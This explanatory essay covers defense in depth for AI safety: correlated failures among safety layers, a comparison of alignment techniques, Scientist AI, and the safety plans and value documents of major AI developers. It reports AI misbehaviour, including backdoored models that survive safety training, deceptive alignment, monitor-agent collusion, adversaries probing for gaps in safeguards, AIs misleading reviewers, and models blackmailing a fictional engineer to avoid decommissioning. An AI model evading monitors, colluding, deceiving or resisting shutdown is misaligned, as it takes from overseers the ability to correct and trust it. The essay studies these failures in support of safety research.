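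Formally verified software would give both human hackers and a misaligned AI fewer ways to break in, but it wouldn't remove all of them. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover.

Proof is therefore a strong layer where people can state precisely what must not happen, but it needs other layers to catch errors in its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues want operators to monitor an AI while it runs and switch to a trustworthy backup if the world model seems wrong. For the tank, the backup could be a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the water gets too high, as long as a hard frost can't freeze both the switch and the level sensor.

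## Seven alignment techniques and the ways they fail together

Any plan that combines safety measures can fail if one cause disables several of them at once, as when frost freezes both a tank's float switch and its level sensor. Plans for AI may be especially prone to this because many alignment techniques train the same kind of model with the same kind of feedback.

In *defense in depth*, each layer should be able to prevent the harm by itself, so harm occurs only if every layer fails. Nuclear plants are the usual example. Operators try to make normal operation very reliable, but they also monitor for trouble and prepare for emergencies. The psychologist James Reason pictured such protections as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

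Holes sometimes line up by chance, but a single cause can also open several of them. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all the emergency generators. Having many generators didn't help much, because one wave could reach most of them.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether alignment techniques share a weakness. They prefer defense in depth to what they call the unitary model of AI safety, the search for one extremely dependable technique. A catastrophe would be so bad that its probability must be kept tiny, and they doubt that any single technique can do this. Current methods are not completely reliable, and every method depends on things that can fail, such as programmers and hardware.

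That last reason applies to a stack of techniques too. If the same few engineers build every layer, one misunderstanding can weaken all the layers. Dung and Mai also cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a language model a hidden habit of misbehaving whenever a certain trigger appeared. Three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove the habit.

### How much ten weak layers are worth

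Dung and Mai illustrate the appeal of layers with a calculation. One technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. If disaster requires ten techniques to fail, each fails 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten techniques fail whenever one does, the chance is 10%, ten times the chance with the single technique.

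Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Engineers who assess nuclear plants often use the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that disables every similar component at once. Beta is the shared fraction. Suppose it is 5%. Each layer then fails 0.5% of the time from the shared cause and 9.5% of the time from causes of its own, so n layers all fail with a probability of about 0.005 + 0.095ⁿ:

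| Layers that each fail 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared | All fail, if every failure is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.50% | 10% |

With a beta of 5%, two layers are slightly worse than the single 1% technique, and ten are only twice as good. Adding layers beyond three hardly helps, because the shared cause keeps the failure rate from falling below 0.5%, which is 50 million times the rate for ten independent layers. Reducing beta works better. With a beta of 1%, three layers fail together about 0.2% of the time, which is lower than any number of layers can reach with a beta of 5%.

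For the same reason, Dung and Mai think that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others. Suppose a developer has one layer that fails 10% of the time and can add one more. The first candidate fails only 5% of the time, but half of its failures come from a cause that also defeats the existing layer, so both layers would fail together about 2.7% of the time. The second candidate fails 20% of the time, but independently of the existing layer, so both would fail together only 2% of the time.

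### Six techniques close to current practice

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques that aim to make an AI safe through its training or design. Two of them train a model using judgments of its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these judgments, a second model learns to predict them, and developers use the predictions to train the first model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human judgments with those of an AI that follows written principles.

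Three more techniques are meant to help people supervise AIs more capable than themselves. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI in the hope that it will learn what the supervisor intended without copying the supervisor's mistakes. In experiments, this has worked on some tasks but not all. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human picks the winner, on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones that weaker AIs can do. A new AI learns from the results to do the whole task, and the person then uses it to take on a harder one.

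In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns to change how the model behaves.

### Scientist AI

The seventh technique, Scientist AI, differs most from how companies now build AI. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it. LawZero compares the system to an ideal scientist, who understands the laws of nature but has no preference about what happens. Its core is a predictor that answers questions with probabilities. If an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, for instance, the predictor can estimate how likely the patch is to cause damage, and its training gives it no reason to prefer either result.

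Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rely on two features of the training to achieve this. One is a plan to rewrite most training text as a record of who said what. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The predictor should treat this as evidence that the company made the statement, and work out separately whether the product is safe. Likewise, when it reads about people who want to survive or win, it should learn that people have such wishes without adopting them.

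The training also never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A system rewarded for real-world results would have a reason to steer them. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed dataset, although a later version could learn from a larger one.

Ordinary program code, which people can audit, then controls how the system uses the predictions. Before it releases an answer or lets an agent act, the code gets the predictor's estimate of how likely that answer or action is to cause a particular harm, and blocks it if the probability is above a set threshold.

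Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would probably cause a serious harm even behind this guardrail. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly generated ones with a similar training score, times the factor by which training might increase that share. If the share is one in a billion and training increases it at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million.

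Those values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small. A predictor could cause a large, difficult harm only by underestimating risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and the training gives it no signal to do that. The guarantee doesn't cover harms from honest mistakes, misuse of an honest predictor, agents that developers build on top of it, or interactions between predictors. Bengio and colleagues also specify what rewriting the training text has to achieve, but they don't give a finished algorithm for it.

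LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of Scientist AI. In September, it announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that evaluates the actions of other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *AI Safety* also presents Scientist AI as one part of a defense in depth, so even the most ambitious of the seven techniques may first be used as one layer among several.

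### Seven conditions that could defeat them

A *failure mode*, in Dung and Mai's usage, is a condition in which a technique has a real chance of failing to provide safety. They pick seven that could affect many different techniques:

1. *Safety tax.* Developers can't or won't pay the cost of making a system safe. Dung and Mai give the example of a proposal to build only AI as capable as that of 2010. Such AI can't cause a catastrophe, but too many people have reason to build something better.
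2. *Capability jumps.* AI becomes extremely capable, or improves so suddenly that a technique that worked on one generation fails on the next.
3. *Early deception.* Strong tendencies toward deceptive alignment appear early in a model's development, so the model can fake its way through later safety training.
4. *Collusion.* AI systems cooperate to defeat a safeguard in which one of them monitors or trains another.
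5. *Emergent misalignment.* Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated areas.
6. *Hard checking.* Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it, so feedback from people or AI is unreliable.
7. *Bad generalization.* A model draws the wrong lesson from its safety training, for example that it should be honest only in situations like the ones it trained on.

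In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai think the condition could make the technique fail, and a question mark means they consider it unclear.

| | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **RLAIF** | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
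| **Weak-to-strong generalization** | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **AI debate** | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Representation engineering** | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| **Scientist AI** | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| **Iterated amplification** | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

A short argument supports each rating. RLHF gets a "no" for collusion because its feedback comes from people. Debate gets a "yes" for capability jumps because people might be no better at judging superintelligent debaters than gorillas would be at judging human ones. Representation engineering gets a "no" for emergent misalignment because it could probably suppress the internal patterns associated with "evil" characters, to which other researchers have traced the problem.

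The paper's table and text disagree in places. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, since the AIs working on different parts of a task could still become superhuman, but the table lists it as prone to neither. In the text, very capable AI is also a failure mode for Scientist AI, because agency might emerge in a sufficiently capable system or a superintelligent chatbot might manipulate people without being an agent, but the table leaves this question open.

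These differences affect the conclusions. Dung and Mai describe Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but if the text is correct, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering.

### Cheap techniques overlap most

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization all have a low safety tax. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same failure modes, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A developer who used all three would still face five conditions in which they could all fail. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to how companies build language models. All three techniques work on a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a vast amount of text, and they all depend on somebody being able to judge its outputs.

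Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering could still work when feedback is unreliable or the debaters collude. According to the table, the only failure mode they share is bad generalization. Dung and Mai overlook this exception when they write that representation engineering is prone to deception but not to debate's other failure modes. They recommend much more research on how to add debate to current training methods, since nobody has shown that it works in a leading AI system.

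Applying the same method to the other pairs shows that representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure modes. However, the table lists the safety tax as the one condition that would defeat Scientist AI, and a technique that nobody adopts because of that tax adds no layer of protection.

Unlike the other six conditions, in which a technique fails while a developer is using it, the safety tax may keep the developer from using it at all. RLHF became standard partly because it makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers, which companies want anyway. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, so Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for it. They suggest publicly funded projects instead, and LawZero's Canadian and German funding fits that description. But a publicly funded guardrail protects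 people only if the companies that run AI agents install it and accept the delays and blocked actions it causes.

Taxes also accumulate as a developer adds layers. If each layer reduces a system's performance by 5%, ten layers leave about 60% of the original performance. A company with less careful competitors will probably drop some layers, which is one reason Dung and Mai want political action to make developers more willing to accept these taxes.

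### What the ratings leave out

Dung and Mai based the ratings on judgment rather than measurement, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They do not estimate how likely each condition is. If strong early deception turned out to be very rare, for instance, four of the "yes" entries would hardly matter.

Two techniques that share a failure mode also don't always fail together. Suppose a dangerous condition arises 5% of the time, and when it does, each technique has an independent 50% chance of failing. Each technique then fails 2.5% of the time overall, and both fail together 1.25% of the time. That is 20 times the rate if their failures were fully independent, but adding the second technique still halves the risk. The table marks the shared condition but doesn't show whether both techniques always fail under it or only sometimes do.

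Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they consider promising parts of a defense in depth because they differ so much from training techniques. Developers' actual plans include these measures. The table is therefore a good reason not to count three similar training methods as three layers, but it doesn't show that all the parts of such a plan would fail together.

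### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence more directly. In the 1970s, some proposed making software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority answer. This approach, called N-version programming, works very well if the versions fail independently.

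For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple missile defense system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same written requirements, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

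Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

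The students made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Using two universities didn't prevent this, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed turned up at both. The programmer with the most experience of such systems also made several of the same mistakes.

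Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. They also noted that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. Dung and Mai want AI researchers to do something similar.

Programs written by AI agents also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of a million inputs, 429 caused two or more programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric error of drawing the circle through three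 points when they needed the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419. About 32% of the groups failed on at least one input, and these groups averaged about 416 failures each, so nearly all of them were close to the maximum. Voting had removed most of the mistakes peculiar to one program but left those that a majority shared. These shared mistakes put a floor under the failure rate, the same kind that the beta-factor model predicts.

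### Language models that err alike

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions, which matters for any safeguard in which one model checks another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer:

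| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to agree more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A monitor bought from a competitor may therefore be less independent than it seems.

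Part of the agreement may come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which random choice doesn't account for. The agreement is still a problem for anyone who relies on a second model to catch errors, because tempting wrong answers are the most important errors to catch. The percentages don't show how often both models are wrong, so they can't simply replace beta in the layering calculation.

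*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common, so the measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Even after this correction, leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

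They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%. Accuracy explained part of the overall pattern, but every judge still favored similar models after the researchers controlled for it.

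This is a problem for RLAIF, in which one AI evaluates another and the two may start as copies of the same model. Dung and Mai worry that the two might collude. But even without collusion, an evaluator can miss an error because it would have made the same one, and none of the seven failure modes covers this directly. For weak-to-strong generalization, Goel and colleagues found that the stronger model gained more from its training on tasks where it differed more from its weak supervisor.

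Both studies found that more capable models shared more errors. The models they tested are now well behind the leading ones, and a multiple-choice exam is not much like a safety incident. But if the trend has continued, checks by a second model have become less independent while developers have come to rely on them more.

It is hard to measure how strongly the failures of particular safeguards are correlated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that nobody can measure the correlation for a safeguard that never fails in testing. Even when safeguards do fail, a small shared cause is easy to miss. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together in 1% of trials if they are independent, and in 1.4% with a beta of 5%. A tester would need roughly 5,000 trials for a good chance of telling these rates apart, and far more for layers that fail once in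 a thousand trials.

### An adversary that looks for the holes

All these calculations assume that dangerous conditions arise by chance. A capable adversary, whether a person or the AI itself, would search for situations in which every layer fails. Suppose all the layers fail together in 0.5% of situations, as with the floor in the earlier example. An accident is then unlikely on any one occasion. But an adversary who can try 1,000 situations at random has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works, and one who learns from each attempt needs fewer tries.

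Making the layers independent doesn't solve this problem. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together in 0.1% of situations, and 1,000 random attempts have about a 63% chance of finding at least one such situation.

Layers also delay an adversary and give people warning. With 0.5% of situations open, an adversary that tries situations at random will fail about 199 times for every success, and each failure is a chance for people to notice. If the operators detect the first failed attempt and stop the system, the adversary gets only one try, and its chance of success falls back to 0.5%. If they react only after ten failed attempts, its chance is about 5%. The same layers can therefore be nearly worthless or quite strong, depending on how soon people respond.

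Engineers have long used redundancy in this way. Knight and Leveson describe the system that controlled the Airbus A310's wing slats and flaps, which ran two separately written programs at the same time. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures to fly and land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system had to determine which program was right. But if both programs made the same mistake, they would agree, and the system could fail without warning.

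A warning also requires a detectable attempt. A deceptively aligned AI might behave perfectly until it was confident of success, and it could work out the layers' weaknesses without testing them. There would then be no warning, and nobody would know to use the extra time the layers provided.

People also need a safe way to stop. A train can wait at a red signal, but a company that shuts down its AI agents loses money and may fall behind its competitors, especially if most alarms are false. Bostrom had the same worry about tripwires. The way operators responded when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026 is therefore better evidence about the value of a warning than any of these calculations.

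## How AI developers combine technical layers with written principles

AI companies' safety plans include the monitoring, testing and security measures that Dung and Mai left out of their comparison. One of the most detailed plans is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It describes how the company intends to avoid "severe harm", meaning an incident serious enough to significantly harm humanity, while building AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

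For most risks, a company can release its product in stages, watch for problems and fix them. That approach doesn't work for catastrophic harms, so the precautions have to come first. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule it out by calculation. But early precautions rest on limited evidence, so some will turn out to be excessive or unnecessary.

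### Which risks the plan covers

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm, because stopping a malicious person takes different measures from stopping a malicious AI. All four of their categories could affect a power grid (the hacker and the overloaded line are their own examples):

| Risk | Who is at fault | How it might harm a power grid | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
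| **Misuse** | The user | A hacker gets an AI to help attack the grid. | Yes |
| **Misalignment** | The AI | An AI that runs the grid does something it knows its developer wouldn't want. | Yes |
| **Mistakes** | Nobody | An AI doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. | No |
| **Structural risks** | No single person or system | Rival operators' AIs keep cutting spare capacity to match each other's prices, until a heat wave overwhelms the grid. | No |

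The plan doesn't cover mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. It also leaves out structural risks, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which are hard for a single developer to create. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a structural risk, so the plan doesn't address it. The plan also postpones dealing with any new dangers that superintelligence might bring.

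Shah and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They call the plan "a roadmap rather than a solution" and say that, compared with the technical measures, governance is "equally if not more important."

### A harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose a hacker wants an AI's help to shut down a regional power grid. DeepMind's first safeguard is to test the model, before the hacker has access to it, on tasks that stand in for the skills such an attack would need. If the model scores below a set threshold, the company concludes that it couldn't cause severe harm in this way and adds no special protection.

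If during this test the testers fail to uncover everything the model can do, the company may never put the other layers in place.

If the model does have the skills, the company can restrict them to vetted users, such as people who defend power grids. A hacker might still get in, perhaps by posing as one of these users, but the developers have also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The hacker may then look for a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets around this training. The company also monitors the conversation. It can use a classifier that estimates the probability of harm, signals from inside the model, or human reviewers, and it can restrict users who often set off alarms.

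Ideally, the model wouldn't know how to attack a grid at all. Shah and colleagues say that removing a dangerous ability has proved technically hard to achieve and might also make the model too much worse at legitimate work. In 2026, Anthropic reported on a method that confines such knowledge to separate modules of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. The developer could then switch a module on only for the grid's defenders.

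The hacker could avoid most of these obstacles by stealing the model's weights, running the model on their own computers without a monitor or account checks, and retraining it to stop refusing. Suppose refusals stop 95% of serious attempts and monitoring catches 90% of the rest, so 0.5% succeed. If each layer let through only a tenth as many, 0.005% would succeed. But neither improvement would reduce the chance that a capable criminal steals the weights, which might be 1% each year. The plan therefore includes security measures such as limiting how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval.

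One layer, which Shah and colleagues call societal readiness, works outside DeepMind. It includes using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before anyone attacks. This layer still helps if a hacker has stolen the model's weights or switches to another developer's model that has no safeguards. Such a switch could make all of DeepMind's other precautions pointless.

DeepMind has a red team that tests the layers by trying to defeat them. Real attackers may put in much more effort, so the team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Shah and colleagues also want the red team to be separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. That should help, although Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes despite working separately.

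### When the AI is the adversary

Now suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a slow database. The agent finds that it can do so by switching off the log that records who has changed what, and it understands that its developer wouldn't want this. (If it didn't understand, Shah and colleagues would call this a mistake.)

DeepMind first tries to train a model that wouldn't do something like switch off a database's log to make it faster. This requires good judgments of the model's work, which are hard to get once the model is more capable than its judges. A person who sees only that the database is faster might approve. With *amplified oversight*, the developers use AI to help people judge as well as they would if they understood all of the model's reasons. For example, a second copy of the model might point out that the log was switched off.

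The developers then train the model on these judgments. The model may still behave badly in situations unlike those in its training, so they look for situations that cause failures and add them to the training data. Shah and colleagues call this robust training.

DeepMind's researchers think these methods could be enough in principle, but that "in practice there will remain some holes". They therefore also try to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, by treating it like an employee who might be a spy. For example, an agent that works on a database doesn't need permission to switch off the log. A cheap monitor can check everything the agent does and pass anything suspicious to a more capable, more expensive one. This approach is "AI control" in the narrow sense that goes back to Redwood Research.

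| What goes wrong | The layer that should catch it | What could defeat that layer |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer looks good to human judges. | Amplified oversight | The AI critics miss the flaw too, or help to hide it. |
| The model behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation. | Robust training | Nobody thought to include a similar situation. |
| The model has bad aims despite its training. | Access control | The agent needs broad permissions to do its job. |
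| The agent misuses permissions it needs. | Monitoring | The monitor is also misaligned, or doesn't understand what the agent is doing. |

Training and monitoring may depend on the same method. Shah and colleagues suggest using amplified oversight for the most capable monitors as well as for training. If it misses a trick during training, the model won't learn to avoid that trick, and a monitor that uses the same method may miss it too. The monitor would then be best at catching the misbehavior that training had already discouraged. Access control doesn't have this weakness, because an agent without permission to change the log can't switch the log off, however convincing its reasons are.

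The plan does protect the monitor's independence in one way. Shah and colleagues warn against training the model to avoid whatever the monitor flags, since the model might only learn to hide its bad behavior.

More recent evidence shows that monitors can fail even when they aren't misaligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes AIs whose reports convinced AI reviewers that they had accomplished things they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. In May, Anthropic published test transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading monitoring systems.

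### OpenAI's layers and Anthropic's portfolio

OpenAI adopted defense in depth as a principle in 2025. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that probably "no single intervention is the 'solution'" and compares the company's approach to that of aerospace and nuclear power. During training, OpenAI teaches models its safety values, how to handle conflicting instructions, how to be reliable when uncertain, and how to resist manipulative inputs. After release, it relies on monitoring, information security and intelligence from public sources. The four kinds of training all act on the same model, so by Dung and Mai's reasoning they probably shouldn't count as four separate layers.

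OpenAI describes a broader set of risks than DeepMind does, including societal disruption such as rising inequality or authoritarian governments pulling ahead of democracies. However, it says societies will have to find democratic ways to decide about such tradeoffs, so it also leaves much of this risk to others.

Both companies assume that AI will improve without huge jumps. OpenAI once thought of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a sudden event, and at first it withheld its GPT-2 model out of caution. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Shah and colleagues assume that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't produce large, sudden jumps in ability, although progress could be very fast in calendar time. If this assumption is wrong, both plans are weaker. In *On OpenAI's Safety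 and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but he strongly disagreed with several of them.

Anthropic gave a different reason for combining methods in March 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and it considers three scenarios:

- **Optimistic.** Existing techniques, such as training on human feedback, are already largely sufficient. The main remaining dangers are misuse and social upheaval.
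- **Intermediate.** Catastrophe is a plausible outcome, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic.** People can't control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic wanted a portfolio of research that would be useful in all three scenarios. This differs from defense in depth, where several layers protect the same system at the same time, because the parts of a portfolio are bets on different scenarios. If the problem turns out to be medium-hard, for example, only one of a company's five research programs might produce a method that works. The portfolio would have succeeded, but the company would have only one layer of protection.

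In a pessimistic scenario, none of the safety techniques would work. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop the development of dangerous AI. The company warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has enough evidence that it isn't. So the plan's success could depend on whether other institutions can stop AI development, and whether a company is willing to report that its own product can't be made safe.

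### Who chooses the values

Under DeepMind's plan, an AI is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues hope for techniques that could align a model with any target, which would give governments something to regulate. Someone still has to choose the target, though, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing how they want their models to behave.

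OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized it around five values. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the values:

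- **Faithfulness to human intent** is the foundation, and means understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them.
- **Harm minimization** means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- **Honesty and transparency** require the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it is doing and what it is unsure of.
- **Human agency** means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
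- **Care** covers attention to the people affected, respect for social and professional norms, and reliable work.

These values can conflict, so the Spec also has a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. For instance, a model should approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a one-sided debate speech, but the model shouldn't take a side merely because it guesses that the user would like it to.

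Under the absolute limits in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), people should never use the company's models to facilitate critical and high severity harms, such as crimes against humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these limits unchanged.

He also quotes a passage that bears on Yudkowsky's distinction between what people decide and what they would want if they knew more. The model may consider that a user might later regret sending an angry email, and can tell them so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI therefore rejects letting an AI act on people's extrapolated wishes, at least without asking them. This avoids a kind of paternalism, but it also means a model will let people make mistakes it can foresee.

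Under a new section, the model should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and report any evidence that it is misaligned. Such a rule works only if training gets the model to follow it, so it can't replace the independent shutdown button that Carey wanted.

Anthropic sets out its principles in Claude's constitution, a document of about 20,000 words that describes the values, character and ethical framework the company wants Claude to have. The technical blog ice-ice-bear (2026) dates the constitution's publication to January 21, 2026. In *Scaling Laws*, an episode of a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic created it and uses it in training. Askell leads the company's work on Claude's personality.

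Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as a description of a good character. He thinks the October revision widened this difference. OpenAI retired sections called "love humanity" and "be curious", treating them as guidance on style, but he doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style. OpenAI's explanation puts more emphasis on judgment and values, so the two companies' aims may be more alike than their documents. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model has broken a rule than whether it has a good character. A good character might handle unforeseen situations better, but only if training produces it.

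Training a model to serve people's intentions also creates a problem when those intentions are bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk that people will use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. They show that alignment need not have this effect in principle, but conclude that safeguards against misuse, and especially good governance, seem essential. Alignment training can therefore increase the need for other parts of a combined strategy.

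OpenAI says that society should set broad limits on how AI behaves, and it has asked the public for input. It has funded experiments in making decisions about model behavior democratically, and it publishes its Model Spec partly so that people can comment on it. For the 2025 version, it also ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". However, OpenAI writes the final text, and people can suggest changes but can't vote them in. A thousand users also don't represent everyone the product affects.

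### Teaching a model the reasons

Publishing a constitution doesn't make a model follow it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tries to teach a model these principles and gives some evidence about what works.

In 2025, Anthropic put leading models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, tried to blackmail him.

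Kutasov and colleagues think this happened mainly because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with no examples of Claude using tools as an agent. In their view, the model fell back in an unfamiliar situation on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. Consistent with this, one model misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

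The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar temptations. The researchers generated thousands of them and kept only the transcripts in which the AI behaved well. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

| Additional training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehavior |
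|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the last dataset, a person asks the AI for help with a problem they could solve by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI never faces a temptation itself. Training on this data worked as well as training on the largest set of direct examples, and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior, whereas direct training on temptations had lowered the test score without improving results on separate audits.

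To produce this data, Claude wrote the dilemmas and a first draft of the advice, then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. Without this rewriting step, the misbehavior rate rose to 19%.

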